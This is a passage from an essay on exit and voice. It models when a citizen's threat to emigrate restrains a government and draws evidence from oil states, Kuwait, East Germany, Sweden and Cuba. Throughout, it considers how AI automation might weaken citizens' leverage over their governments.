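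Próspera responded by asking the government for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Cruz (2026) wrote in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones were still legally void on September 24. By late October a new push to revive them had begun, and Tercera Información reported that popular movements were mobilizing against what they saw as a surrender of national sovereignty.

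A jurisdiction founded this way depends on its host's promise, which a later legislature or court may not keep. Arbitration can make breaking the promise expensive, but it may not restore the zone's powers. It also protects investors, while someone who moved to Próspera only because she preferred its rules has no comparable claim. The dispute is also a conflict between exit and voice, because giving some people a right to found a jurisdiction can take away other people's say over what happens in their country. The zones were a central issue in the Honduran elections of 2021 and 2025.

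### Can a small jurisdiction run its own AI?

If AI did most of the work, even a new jurisdiction with secure land would have to run its economy, administration and defenses on its own computers or someone else's. Most of the computing capacity is in a few countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15 percent. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025, using data from Oxford University, that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations used for AI work.

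A small jurisdiction could rent computing capacity abroad, but the provider or its government could cut off the service overnight. Buying chips and running freely downloadable models would be safer, because the machines would keep working after a dispute with the supplier. The chips would still need replacing within some years, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Even the wealthy United Arab Emirates, which announced plans in May 2025 for one of the world's largest AI campuses, needs US export licenses for the American chips.

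A country can depend on imports and still govern itself. Luxembourg, for example, buys its fuel and weapons abroad but writes its own laws. A country that supplies computing capacity may care little about how a small customer organizes its schools or marriages, but a lot about its military ties and AI rules. Small jurisdictions might therefore be free to differ on schools and marriage but not on military ties or AI. A community that banned AI labor would need much less computing capacity for its economy, but it would still have to defend itself against neighbors with plenty of that capacity, or find an ally willing to defend it.

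## The view that exit restrains only governments that need the leaver

Founding a new jurisdiction is so hard that most people who want to escape a government will have to move to an existing one. Whether their threat to leave improves the government they live under may depend on how much that government would lose if they left. Clark and colleagues formalize this idea as a game.

### A game between a citizen and a government

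The game begins after the government has taken something from a citizen, such as money through a new tax or one of her civil rights. The thing taken is worth 1, and the other values are measured on that scale. E is what the citizen gets by leaving, compared with staying and accepting the loss. c is what she loses by protesting, which can range from an afternoon of her time to her freedom if she is imprisoned. L is what the government gains from a citizen who stays and cooperates.

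The citizen moves first and can leave, stay silent or protest. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then leaves or stays.

| Outcome | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government yields | 1 − c | L |
| She protests in vain and leaves | E − c | 1 |
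| She protests in vain and stays | −c | 1 + L |

In the last move of the game, a citizen whose protest has failed will leave if E is greater than 0. The government can foresee whether she will leave. If it expects her to stay, ignoring her brings it 1 + L and yielding brings only L, so it ignores her however much it needs her. If it expects her to leave, ignoring her brings 1 and yielding brings L, so it yields only if L is greater than 1. A protest therefore succeeds only if the citizen has somewhere better to go and the government values her cooperation more than what it took.

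Suppose that E = 0.4, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5. The citizen protests because she knows the government would rather give in and get 1.5 than lose her and get 1. She ends up with 0.8, compared with 0.4 if she had left. Now let L fall to 0.3. The government would ignore a protest, and protesting would lose her 0.2, so she just leaves and gets 0.4, while the government keeps what it took. If E also falls to −0.2, she stays without protesting and gets 0, while the government gets 1.3.

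Better opportunities abroad do little for the people left behind when L is low. If a new visa raises E from 0.4 to 0.8 while L stays at 0.3, a citizen who leaves gets 0.4 more than before, but the government still keeps the 1 and has no reason to treat anyone else differently. Very good opportunities can have the same result even when L is high. With E = 0.9 and L = 1.5, the government would yield if she protested, but she does better by leaving at once. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why rich people often leave repressive countries that they might have had the power to change.

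In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything from the citizen. If it needs her and knows she could leave, it takes nothing, since it would only have to give it back. The people with the most influence may therefore never need to protest or leave, which makes their influence hard to observe. The silence of people who cannot leave doesn't show whether the government needs them, because it would ignore them either way. Most observers thought East Germany's government could do without its citizens' support until 1989, when a way out opened through Hungary and mass protests followed.

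Uncertainty can protect people who have nowhere to go. Let p be the probability, in the government's estimation, that a protester will leave if it ignores her. Ignoring her then brings it 1 + (1 − p)L on average, while yielding brings L, so it yields if

p > 1 / L

With L = 1.5, the government gives in if it thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to leave, and a bluffer can benefit. If L falls to 1.1, it has to be 91 percent sure. So as governments come to need people less, those who cannot leave would lose their protection before those who can.

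The game defines exit broadly enough to include withdrawing a vote or some work, which people who could never emigrate can still do. Its result therefore does not show that everyone who has to stay in a jurisdiction is powerless.

### When residents cost more than they pay

Revenue gives a rough idea of one part of L. Suppose residents supply 60 percent of a government's revenue. If a tenth of them leave, and they paid about as much as everyone else, the government loses 6 percent of its revenue, enough to force painful cuts. If oil or AI companies supply nearly all the revenue and residents supply only 3 percent, the government loses 0.3 percent when the same share of residents leaves.

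The government also stops paying for the leavers' schools, hospitals and pensions. Let s be the share of revenue that residents supply, g the share of the budget that goes on services to them, and x the fraction who leave. If the budget balances and spending on services falls in proportion, the net loss is

x · (s − g)

With g at 40 percent, the government that relies on its residents' taxes loses 2 percent of its budget when a tenth of them leave, while the other government saves 3.7 percent. Real savings would be smaller, because a school with fewer pupils still has to be maintained, but the second government still has no fiscal reason to persuade people to stay.

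Clark and colleagues assume that L, the value to the government of the citizen staying, is always positive. But L is negative if the citizen costs the government more than she brings in and it gets nothing else from her. The government would then benefit if she carried out a threat to leave. With L = −0.3, it has 0.7 if she stays silent and 1 if she goes, so it might even pay her to leave.

### Why other countries may not want them either

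The same calculation applies in reverse to the country that people hope to move to. An immigrant who pays as much in taxes and costs as much in public spending as the average resident improves the budget of a government funded by taxes on work, but worsens the budget of one funded by AI profits. Many countries already select immigrants for their skills or wealth. If work lost its value everywhere, E would fall along with L. The citizen who used to win 0.8 by protesting would then get 0, because she would also have lost the 0.4 she could once have had by leaving.

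The order in which countries automate would therefore matter. If a worker's own country automates first, other countries may still want her, so she has some time to escape a government that no longer needs her. If other countries automate first, her own government still needs her but knows she has nowhere to go, so in the game it can ignore her protests.

Full automation could leave people in poor countries in the worst position, with the most to gain by moving but little to offer the countries they wanted to move to. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have been able to catch up with rich ones because they had plenty of underused labor, which became much more productive once they imported modern equipment and methods. Full automation would remove that advantage, and incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital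 each country started with.

Countries also admit refugees and their own citizens' relatives, often at a cost to the budget, and a country that AI had made very rich could more easily afford to admit them. Some people would still find a country that would take them, but they would depend on the goodwill of its voters or rulers, with no employers lobbying to let them in.

### Evidence from oil states

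Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest real cases of governments that don't need their residents' taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 yearly observations. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the state's earlier score and worldwide changes from year to year.

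Ross estimates that a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, where fuel exports came to about 45 percent of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points because of that reliance. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea that a government's dependence on its people matters, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private growers. The oil effect shrank by about 60 percent but remained when Ross allowed for what is distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula.

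Ross considered several explanations. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, so people may have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends them. They can buy support with jobs and subsidies, or hire more police. Oil can also make a country rich without the schooling and specialized work that tend to accompany democracy elsewhere. Only some of these explanations concern how much a government needs its residents. Subsidies make people more content, and a larger police force raises c, the cost of protest, so oil could hold back democracy even if L stayed the same. The link between taxes and representation is also disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

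A more serious weakness was that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with its own past. Oil states might therefore be less democratic because of some lasting difference in their history or society.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They also compared each country with its own past and found no sign that oil or mineral wealth held back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, 8 appeared less democratic when their resource income was higher, 19 appeared more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

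Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that a study of resource-rich countries alone cannot show what effect resources have. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so faster. They also argued that most of the two centuries were irrelevant because, until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on the companies. According to one study they cited, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Citing Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012), they added that many rulers used the new national oil companies to control patronage and keep it secret.

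A country's yearly chance of becoming a democracy changed at about the same time. Andersen and Ross count a country as an oil producer if its oil income is above $100 per person.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

For major producers, with more than $500 per person, the chance in the later period was 0.74 percent a year, compared with 3.51 percent for all other countries. The effect after 1980 also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own pasts, as Haber and Menaldo had done. Lall (2017) filled gaps in the data statistically, and his results supported Andersen and Ross.

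The reply is persuasive about the timing, but the effect is modest. A $2,618 increase in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the shift is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy within authoritarian oil states since 1984. They believe governments' capture of oil profits caused the shift, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

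They also mostly measure oil income per person, but the argument about dependence concerns the share of a government's revenue that comes from residents. Data on that share covered only 18 countries. In Andersen and Ross's version of Haber and Menaldo's main model, countries that relied more on resource revenue tended to become more democratic before 1980, and this tendency roughly disappeared afterwards. This result supports the argument less strongly than the results for oil income do. These studies all bear on L, but none tests whether oil governments respond less when people emigrate.

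The timing may still be relevant to AI. Oil began to hold back democracy when governments received the profits, several decades after large-scale production started. If AI companies kept most of their profits, a government might become less dependent on workers but would need the companies instead.

Oil also seems to do less harm to countries that are already democratic. Clark and colleagues point to Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all had established democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. This is encouraging for democracies that expect large revenues from AI, but most of these countries still needed their people's work. Norway's fuel exports, for example, were 13 percent of GDP in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait.

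### Kuwait's revocations of citizenship

Since 2024 Kuwait has been taking citizenship away from large numbers of people. In June 2026 its official gazette published decrees revoking the citizenship of 2,192 people, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026). The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported that another 415 people, including a billionaire, lost theirs in October. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported another decision on December 6.

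Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), so the June decrees alone affected about one citizen in 700. Kuwait gets most of its revenue from oil and provides its citizens with generous benefits, so revoking citizenship may save it money, whereas a state that relied on its citizens' income taxes would lose revenue.

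Kuwait's government says it is revoking citizenships that people obtained fraudulently, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). The revocations show that a state can shed members on this scale when it does not rely on their taxes. A government that needed those taxes would have had a reason to overlook old irregularities. The revocations do not show that Kuwait wanted to save money, and it would be unlikely to single out a billionaire for that reason.

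Kuwait still wants residents. Two-thirds of the people living there are foreigners, many of whom came to work, and Al-Monitor reports that the country is trying to attract wealthy foreign residents. It can use foreigners' work and money without giving them a citizen's claims on the state. Someone who loses her citizenship may also stay in Kuwait on those terms. If she has no other nationality, she is left without a passport, so the state has reduced its obligations to her and made it harder for her to leave.

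### What else a government may value

L includes more than tax. Clark and colleagues also count political support and legitimacy, and a government may care about its prestige abroad or simply about its people. Each of these could restrain a government that no longer needed anyone's work, but under different conditions.

Votes matter as long as elections decide who governs. They protect people who stay more than they strengthen a threat to leave, because an incumbent will worry mainly about losing supporters and may be glad to see opponents emigrate. Legitimacy matters when people act on it, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd or a foreign government withholds recognition, and it would matter less if machines replaced the soldiers. A government that cares about its prestige may fear an exodus that rivals will publicize, but it can avoid the embarrassment either by governing better or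 by closing the border.

Officials' own values can lead them to protect people who have no bargaining power, but this protection lasts only as long as officials with those values keep winning power. A constitution can help by making it harder for a later government with different values to take rights away. Clark and colleagues suggest that rulers sometimes accept such limits because investors will not otherwise trust a government that may need them less in the future. Workers who expect to lose their leverage have a similar reason to demand binding rights while they still have it.

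A government also has to gain something by mistreating people. In the game, it yields if L is greater than the value of what it took, so even a weak reason to keep people content can prevent a seizure of little value. A state with enormous AI revenues would gain almost nothing from confiscating household savings. It might gain much more from taking land for data centers or abolishing elections that could remove its leaders, and a small L would not prevent either.

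A government's dependence can also shift to someone outside the country. Clark and colleagues note that foreign aid, like oil, frees a government from relying on its taxpayers but makes it depend on donors. Donors can use this to demand democratic reforms if they can credibly threaten to stop paying. Studies they cite link aid to democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it, when donors were reluctant to abandon allies. The reforms were often superficial, with governments allowing opposition parties but keeping them weak. A government that relied on a foreign supplier of AI might face similar pressure, but only if the supplier cared how the government treated its people.

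### Democracy without useful labor

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labor became comparatively useless. The opposing argument is that industrialization spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize, and that workers will lose political power when they lose economic power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they are "necessary for production" or because they are "sufficient for destruction," and that many people could keep the second kind without the first.

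A small change to the game shows how this would work. Suppose a citizen who cannot leave is able to impose a loss of d on the government if it ignores her. Ignoring her now brings the government 1 + L − d, while yielding brings L, so it yields if

d > 1

Neither E nor L appears in this condition, so a government may have to listen even to a person who cannot leave and contributes nothing. This happens in some autocracies. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the early 1970s. By 2010 Oman had cut deaths of young children from 159 per thousand births to 9, while in Equatorial Guinea they had fallen only from 263 to 109. They attribute such differences to fear of revolt, which led some rulers to spend oil money on the population.

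For this to protect people after automation, their threats would have to remain credible, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. The power would also have to be spread so that large groups could use it but individuals could not. They give the example of a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. Such a worker has power, but a society in which everyone could make that threat might not last long. They want ordinary people to have enough power to demand a say in laws and the distribution of resources, but not enough to cripple the world, and they leave open how to arrange this.

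They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work. When work became less physical, people had to exercise deliberately. Societies might likewise have to make a deliberate effort to maintain the political power that people once got from their jobs. They mainly propose taxing capital heavily and progressively and spreading its ownership, partly through larger inheritances for people who would otherwise receive little. They expect redistribution to be easier in one respect, because a fully automated economy would not need to reward hard work.

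Widely owned capital would again give people something to withhold, provided that they controlled it themselves, rather than a state fund, and that the government depended on the income from it. Trammell and Patel make a good case that democracy can survive after labor loses its value, but their solution depends on people using their present political power to secure a new source of power.

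## The view that leaving weakens protest

Trammell and Patel propose securing a new source of political power. That would take organizers, who may be among the first to leave. According to the fourth view of exit, an open border can therefore weaken a population while helping everyone who leaves.

### Railways and schools

Hirschman came to this idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways were so bad. Trucks had taken much of their business, including peanuts that traveled some 800 miles from the north to the ports, although trains should have had the advantage in hauling bulky freight that far. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman gave two reasons why this competition didn't force the railways to improve. The state covered the railways' losses, so the managers had little to fear from losing customers. And the first customers to switch to trucks were the ones who suffered most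 from delays and would otherwise have complained the loudest.

Who leaves first depends on what has gone wrong. When a shop raises its prices, it first loses the customers who barely thought its goods worth buying. When quality falls instead, it may first lose those who care most about quality, even if they valued the old product most.

Public schools were Hirschman's other main example. If a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education, and can afford to, move their children to private schools. The public school loses the people most likely to press the principal or run for the school board, so it may get worse still and lose more of them. The economist Milton Friedman had praised school vouchers because parents could express their views directly by withdrawing a child, without going through "cumbrous political channels." Hirschman replied that the direct way for parents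 to express their views is to state them.

A manager may even be relieved to see critics go. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which was easier than arguing with them or jailing them.

Buchanan, by contrast, expected that the people most ready to leave would protect everyone else, as careful shoppers keep a supermarket's prices low. The cases differ because a supermarket depends on its sales and has to respond when careful shoppers leave, whereas Nigeria's railways could lose their most demanding customers and carry on as before.

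### Leaving and speaking are separate choices

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had merged two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. A family unhappy with its town's buses can move away quietly, move and explain why in the local newspaper, stay and petition the council, or stay and say nothing. Hirschman had mostly compared leaving quietly with staying and protesting. But people who are prevented from leaving may stay and say nothing instead of protesting.

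A model by Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, shows when people will speak up. Citizens and their leaders divide a benefit worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get q_C and the leaders keep q_L, and these add up to less than 1, so both sides could do better if the citizens stayed. Leaders offer unorganized citizens just enough to keep them, which is q_C. Organized citizens can bargain, and in the model the two sides split the gain from staying together equally. The citizens then get

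q_C + (1 − q_C − q_L) / 2

If organizing costs them w, it is worthwhile only when

w < (1 − q_C − q_L) / 2

Suppose that organizing costs 0.25.

| | q_C | q_L | Gain from organizing, before its cost | Do citizens organize? | Citizens' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Leaving becomes more attractive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | No | 0.40 |
| Leaders need citizens less | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | No | 0.20 |

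In the second row, the citizens have stopped organizing. They are still better off than at the start, because they get 0.4 instead of 0.25 (0.5 minus 0.25 for the organization). A good exit option strengthens people who are already organized but gives everyone else less reason to organize. In the model, citizens can start organizing again whenever they like, but Hirschman feared that people who always had an easy way out would lose the skill of making themselves heard.

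Citizens also stay silent in the third row, but for a different reason. When leaders lose less if citizens leave, an organization has less to win, so citizens are less likely to form one.

### People with no way out

Gehlbach assumes that citizens organize whenever it would benefit them as a group. Clark and colleagues model a game in which a protest works only if the protester could leave, and they also assume that groups have already organized. In practice, organizing is often the hardest part, because each person would rather let others do the work and take the risks.

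Having no way out can make protest easier. The political scientist Luis Medina gives the example of a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to raise water fees fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so the increase affects everyone at once, and each person has reason to expect that others will protest too. People who rarely move also get to know their neighbors, and organizers can draw on those friendships.

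Such protests can work without threatening to overthrow the dictator. If he doubles the fee and sees neighborhoods starting to organize, he learns that he has gone far enough. Rulers sometimes want this information. Ahmed and Stasavage found in 2020 that in agricultural societies, rulers were more likely to set up councils where they had trouble judging how much tax the peasants could bear. A ruler who wants to collect taxes again next year needs to leave farmers enough seed to plant.

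If this is right, a government will respond most when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible, and least in between. In the middle range, leaving is too hard to be a credible threat, but the possibility still keeps some people from protesting. A town with one expensive private school might be in this position. A few parents pay for it, others hope to, and neither group complains much to the public school. Giving people slightly more choice could then make a government less responsive, and only much more choice would help.

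Some evidence supports the part of this argument about people who cannot leave. In a 1974 essay on responses to his book, Hirschman described a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio. Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to respond to neighborhood problems by speaking up. Hirschman attributed this to segregated housing, which made it harder for them to move. However, the survey asked people what they planned to do. Nobody has yet measured how governments respond across the whole range from free exit to none.

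### East Germany before 1989

East Germany tried both an open border and a closed one. About 2.7 million people left for West Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled. In June 1953 a strike over work quotas grew into protests in hundreds of towns, until Soviet tanks crushed them. After that, most people who could not stand the regime could take a train to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city, which was safer than protesting.

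On August 13, 1961, the government closed that route and began to build the Berlin Wall. If exit and voice were simply alternatives, protest should have increased once people could not leave, but for most of the next 28 years protest in East Germany was weaker than in Poland, Hungary or Czechoslovakia. Fear explains much of this, as Barry's objection would suggest.

Even after building the Wall, East Germany got rid of some critics by letting them go to the West. West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, and in 1976 the East German government refused to let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann return from a concert tour in the West. Poland's government could not remove its critics so easily, because there was no second Polish state that would make them citizens.

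In 1984 East Germany tried to relieve pressure by letting about 40,000 people leave. But each departure showed friends and relatives that an application to leave could succeed, and more people applied. Letting critics leave can reduce protest while increasing the number of people who want to follow them.

### The summer and autumn of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began to take down the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on vacation, and thousands waited there that summer for a chance to cross. On the night of September 10, Hungary announced that it would let them through. Other East Germans climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague, and in early October their government agreed to send them west on sealed trains that passed through East Germany. Crowds in Dresden tried to board the trains and fought the police.

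Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving together is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. For example, East Germans who had each come to the West German embassy in Prague to escape were soon making a joint demand in front of television cameras.

Protest grew at the same time. In Leipzig, people marched on Monday evenings after prayers for peace. Lohmann counts demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from September 25 to December 18. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched and the security forces held back. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, and the Wall opened three days later.

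In early September a Berlin newspaper reported that protesters who wanted to leave were marching separately from those who wanted to stay and reform the country. The first group chanted "We want out" and the second "We're staying here." Activists Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig for *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) said the second slogan could mean that they were staying even though they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. The latter meaning was a threat to a government used to sending its critics abroad.

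Hirschman acknowledged that these events did not fit his original argument. The sociologist Detlef Pollack, who had watched them in Leipzig, had already pointed out that exit and voice had worked together. By 1978, when he published *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman had already come to think that emigration might have helped Europe to democratize. In the 1993 essay he argued that the departures of 1989 demoralized the authorities, shook people who had never thought of leaving, and persuaded some of those people to speak out.

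Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested whether leaving weakens protest in a 2003 study comparing emigration and protest across East German counties. They expected departures to encourage protest by showing neighbors that others were unhappy too, but also to hinder it by removing people from the networks of friends and colleagues through which people organize. As they expected, counties with more emigration had more protest, but only up to a point, beyond which heavier emigration went with less protest. In his 2006 book *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff argued that the exodus gave protesters something to rally around.

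The county pattern supports Hirschman's revision, but his first argument still has some force, since very heavy departures seem to weaken protest. It is hard to know how much the departures themselves affected protest. Discontent could have caused both emigration and protest in the same places, and people across the country had another reason to be less afraid of protesting in 1989, when it became clear that the Soviet Union would not send its tanks again. East Germans also protested less while the border was closed than when it started to open, which counts against the idea that people protest most when they have no way out.

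### Swedish emigrants and the unions they left behind

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of the average population, and most went to the United States. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2019) found that the places emigrants left became more politically active. Comparing places with high and low emigration would not show whether emigration caused the change, because a harsh local landlord might drive people out and also prevent those who stayed from organizing. The study therefore needed a cause of emigration unrelated to local politics.

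Between 1864 and 1867, unusual frosts during the growing season ruined harvests in many parts of Sweden. Families near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two main ports for emigrants, could leave more cheaply than families farther away, so the same frost led more people to emigrate from places near a port. In their study of emigration, Karadja and Prawitz relied only on this extra effect of frost near ports, after allowing for the separate effects of frost and of distance. The early emigrants made it easier for others to follow, so the frosts affected how many people left over the next fifty years. Up to half of all emigrants traveled on tickets that someone in America had paid for.

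In the 2018 version of the study, Karadja and Prawitz estimate that doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to about the 90th percentile. They find a clear effect from 1900 onward, but not in the early 1890s, when the labor movement was small. Emigration also increased other kinds of political activity and changed what local governments did.

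| Outcome | Change in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% more | 0.32 points higher |
| Left-wing vote share, 1911–1921 | 10% more | 1.2 points higher |
| Voter turnout, 1911–1921 | 10% more | 0.8 points higher |
| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | Doubled | About 40% of the average higher |

Welfare spending was already higher in these places in 1918, when the richest residents still had up to 40 votes each in local elections. Karadja and Prawitz think this may be a sign that local elites were making concessions, but they cannot rule out other explanations.

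They think emigration helped unions by making it less dangerous to join one. Employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members, but a worker with a cousin in Minnesota had somewhere to go. In 1906 more than a hundred workers left the company town of Ljusne after the main employer, who owned all the buildings, dismissed leading Social Democrats and threatened others with eviction. One organizer who had lost his job said there were "only two places in the world for us, Ljusne or America." Some unions in Stockholm held English classes and helped their members emigrate.

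Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Membership in temperance lodges and independent churches, which had strong American links, did not grow, as it should have if emigrants had been sending American ideas home. The labor movement also did not grow merely because its opponents left, since the effect on membership remains even assuming that none of the emigrants would have joined. Emigration coincided with higher wages and more industrial jobs, and industrial workers were easier to organize. But the effect also appears in membership per industrial worker, so the growth of industry cannot explain all of it.

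The evidence that emigration had any effect on politics is disputed. In a comment on the study, also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), the economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom argues that the frosts could have influenced politics by routes other than emigration. He objects that the study does not control for migration within Sweden, does not control sufficiently for other local differences, and measures emigration with errors that bias the result. He also criticizes its statistical tests, and finds no relationship between emigration and later politics once he corrects these problems. Karadja and Prawitz ran several checks of their own, and found, for example, that frosts outside the growing season had no effect on emigration or politics. But internal migration is a serious difficulty, because they also found that places with more emigrants sent fewer people to other parts of Sweden.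 The study's account of how exit could strengthen voice is convincing, but its evidence that this happened in Sweden is less certain.

Research on Italy suggests that emigration can weaken protest. In a 1974 essay, Hirschman cited a study which found that, in the decade before the First World War, the rural provinces with the least emigration had the most socialist votes and labor militancy. J. S. MacDonald, who made the comparison, thought that differences in land tenure explained why people turned to militancy in some provinces and emigrated from others, so emigration may not have been the reason for the weaker protest. In 2017, Anelli and Peri also found that emigration during the Great Recession had held back political change in Italy.

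### Cuba's safety valve

Cuba is the clearest case of a government that used departures to get rid of opponents. Hundreds of thousands left after the 1959 revolution. Hirschman suggested in 1974 that Fidel Castro allowed this because he wanted to permit very little dissent but did not want an all-powerful secret police. From this Hirschman drew a half-serious rule that a state can control any two of the following, but not all three: how many people leave, how much they protest and how much it represses them. Castro restricted protest and limited repression, so he had to accept a large loss of skilled workers. Stalin allowed neither exit nor protest, which took enormous repression.

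The best-known exodus began in April 1980, when more than 10,000 Cubans crowded into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana and asked to leave the country. Castro opened the port of Mariel to boats from Florida, and about 125,000 people left by October. The government called them scum, organized crowds to abuse them outside their homes, and put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats. After a riot on Havana's seafront in August 1994, Castro again let people leave, and more than 30,000 set off on rafts. Neither exodus led to a protest movement that threatened the government.

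Hirschman thought Castro was lucky that so many Cubans saw Miami as an acceptable second home. Where people can't bear the idea of living abroad, as he believed was true of most Japanese, permission to leave does little to reduce protest.

### What separates the cases

The size of the outflow does not explain why Cuba and East Germany turned out so differently. Slightly over 1 percent of Cubans left through Mariel, and about the same share of East Germans left in 1989 before the Wall opened. Both crises also began with crowds in foreign embassies. Pfaff and Kim's results suggest that size may matter more at the extremes.

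Control over who left was probably more important. Castro chose when to open and close the port of Mariel, and he added people he wanted to get rid of to those leaving. The decisive opening for East Germans was in Hungary, and those who left through it included many young workers whom hospitals and factories could not easily replace. Their departure made the government look weak, while Castro could present Mariel as a purge. Cuba also had Soviet aid to cushion the loss of workers, whereas East Germany was losing Soviet protection.

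Ties to emigrants can strengthen or weaken protest among those who stay, depending on whether they could still follow. Letters and prepaid tickets gave Swedish workers a credible way out, which made them bolder at home. Cubans also had relatives abroad, in Florida, but once the port closed, a worker in Havana could not count on joining them if he lost his job for organizing.

Protesters also need some leverage over the people they confront. Swedish landowners worried about a shortage of labor, and others feared losing young men needed for military service. A public commission produced 21 volumes on emigration and in 1913 recommended improving conditions for ordinary people rather than restricting their departure. If Sweden had had plenty of workers and soldiers to spare, it could have treated emigration as Castro did.

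### If strikes no longer hurt

The Swedish route from exit to voice relied on labor being valuable in both Sweden and America. Workers could risk joining a union because America had jobs for them, and the union had power because Swedish employers needed their work. If machines did that work in both countries, a fired organizer would have no job to emigrate to, and a strike would cost the employer little. Emigration might still affect how people voted, but the bargaining that Karadja and Prawitz describe would disappear.

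East Germany's protests depended less on stopping work. The Leipzig marches took place in the evening, and they succeeded partly because they showed how many people had lost faith in the government. An exodus could still show this even if people's labor were worthless, but West Germany would have to keep admitting those who left. It also mattered that the men facing the crowd on October 9 did not shoot, and automated police would remove that protection.

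People who could not leave would still have a strong reason to organize, perhaps stronger than now if other countries stopped admitting workers. It is less certain that their rulers would listen. A ruler who depends on farmers' taxes has a reason to find out when the farmers are close to ruin, and would lose that reason if the money came from the profits of AI systems instead. An elected government would still need to know what voters wanted.

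If AI made governments less dependent on their workers, they would lose less by letting critics emigrate to reduce protest. When Castro let critics leave, Cuba became quieter but lost doctors and engineers. East Germany built a wall largely because it could not sustain the loss of its workers. A government that did not need these workers could let every critic leave and lose nothing, provided that another country would take them.

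## Has decentralization restrained governments?

Brennan and Buchanan described a government that depends on its residents' taxes and has to compete to keep those residents, unlike one that loses nothing when its critics leave. Their Leviathan hypothesis, that government is smaller where taxing and spending are more decentralized, is one of the most thoroughly tested claims about exit. Forty years of studies partly support it, mainly where local governments raise their own taxes. Even there, it is hard to tell whether competition has curbed greedy governments or kept well-meaning ones from providing what their residents want.

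### Measuring size and decentralization

Most tests compare the size of government in places with more and less decentralization, after adjusting for differences in income, population and similar factors. Size usually means total public revenue or spending as a share of the economy. In a review of these tests, *Fiscal decentralisation and the size of government*, Golem (2010) leans toward spending because revenue excludes money that governments borrow or create.

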